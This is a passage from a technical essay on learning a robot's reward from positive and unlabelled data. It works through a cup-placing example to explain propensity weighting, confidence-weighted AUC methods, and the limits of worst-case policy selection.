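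Hsieh, Niu and Sugiyama (2018), in *Classification from Positive, Unlabeled and Biased Negative Data*, correct for this by using the biased set only for the kinds of failure it represents. If those make up a share ρ of all outcomes, the risk is

R = α · P⁺ + ρ · B⁻ + (1 − α − ρ) · Q⁻,

where Q⁻ is the average loss on the remaining failures. They estimate the last term mainly from the pool, giving each unlabelled outcome less weight the more likely it is to be good or to belong to the certified kinds. The designer has to know both α and ρ, and the good examples still have to be a fair sample.

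A second pool of unlabelled data can replace that last requirement. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) allows the positive examples to differ arbitrarily from the good outcomes the designer now cares about. The method needs unlabelled data from both the old setting and the new one, and failures must have the same distribution in both. An owner who marked states in her old kitchen could use this method in a new one if the robot fails in the same ways there.

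### Asking how often such outcomes are good

The owner could also give a number with each mark, saying how likely an outcome with those features is to be good. If she gives 0.55 for the cupboard and 0.80 for the dishwasher, the propensities follow from e(x) = s(x)/y(x). With only three places, this amounts to asking her for the answer, but with camera images, numbers on a few marks could help with thousands of unmarked kitchens.

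In *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-Unlabeled Data with Confidence*, Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) weight each marked outcome by r(x)/s(x), where r(x) is the stated confidence and s(x) is the rate at which marks occur. The weighted marks therefore count in proportion to r(x), whatever the propensities are. The method needs neither α nor c, but every kind of good outcome must have some chance of a mark, because if she never marks a cup on the drying rack, there is no mark to reweight.

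The owner's numbers do not have to be accurate to rank outcomes. Kumagai and colleagues prove that any strictly increasing distortion of the true probabilities leads to the same best ranking. A reward needs more than a correct ranking, because policies are compared by their average reward. Suppose the owner reports the square of each true probability, which gives 0.30 for the cupboard and 0.64 for the dishwasher. A policy that reaches the dishwasher half the time and otherwise uses the cloth averages 0.32 and beats the cupboard, although it succeeds only 40 per cent of the time and the cupboard succeeds 55 per cent of the time.

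The experiments measured the AUC, the chance that a random good outcome scores above a random bad one. On six datasets with 25 to 100 marks each, the method was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best. On handwritten digits, it scored 0.898, compared with 0.877 when every confidence was set to 1. However, the confidences came from a classifier trained on 10,000 fully labelled examples, which a designer with only marks does not have. On two other datasets, where the confidences were averaged from human annotators, the method only matched the best competing methods. On one of these datasets, the annotators' average confidence was close to 1, so it contained little information.

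### Acting on what remains uncertain

Some uncertainty will remain, but the robot still has to put the cups somewhere. It could choose the policy with the best worst-case result across every y(x) that fits the evidence, rather than commit to one candidate goal.

Before the audit, y(x) can be anything from s(x) to 1. The worst cases are 0.4 for the cupboard, 0.2 for the dishwasher and 0 for the cloth, so the robot uses the cupboard. All the lower limits can hold at once, so a policy's worst-case success rate is its average s(x). Treating every unmarked outcome as a failure is therefore the most cautious reward for a designer who knows nothing about the propensities, even though it is a poor estimate of what the owner wants.

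After the audit, the lower ends of the intervals are 0.47 for the cupboard and 0.69 for the dishwasher, so the robot switches to the dishwasher. The cupboard turned out to be the worse choice, but the earlier guarantee that it would succeed in at least 40 per cent of runs was correct, since it succeeds in about 55 per cent. The audit raises the guarantee to 69 per cent, with a small chance that the interval is wrong.

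The main objection to this rule is that it can be too cautious. Suppose a success is worth 1 to the owner, a failure is worth −1, and leaving the cups on the table is worth 0. A place is then worth 2y(x) − 1. Before the audit, the worst cases are −0.2 for the cupboard and −0.6 for the dishwasher, so the robot leaves the cups on the table. Their actual values are about 0.1 and 0.6, so either would have been better for the owner. The gate that Xu and Denil use is cautious in a similar way, since it withholds reward from unfamiliar states even when they are good. The worst-case rule also depends on which possibilities the designer allows. If the designer allows that any number of the marks might be mistakes, every lower limit falls to zero and the worst case is the same for every place.

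Caution can prevent the robot from collecting the evidence that would make caution unnecessary. Suppose the robot has put the cups on an open shelf ten times, and the owner checked all ten runs and approved nine. The 95 per cent interval for the shelf's approval rate starts at about 0.56, below the dishwasher's 0.69, so the robot stops using the shelf and the interval never narrows. If the owner told it to try the shelf 40 more times and approved 36 of those runs, the interval would start at 0.78, and the robot would choose the shelf under the same cautious rule.
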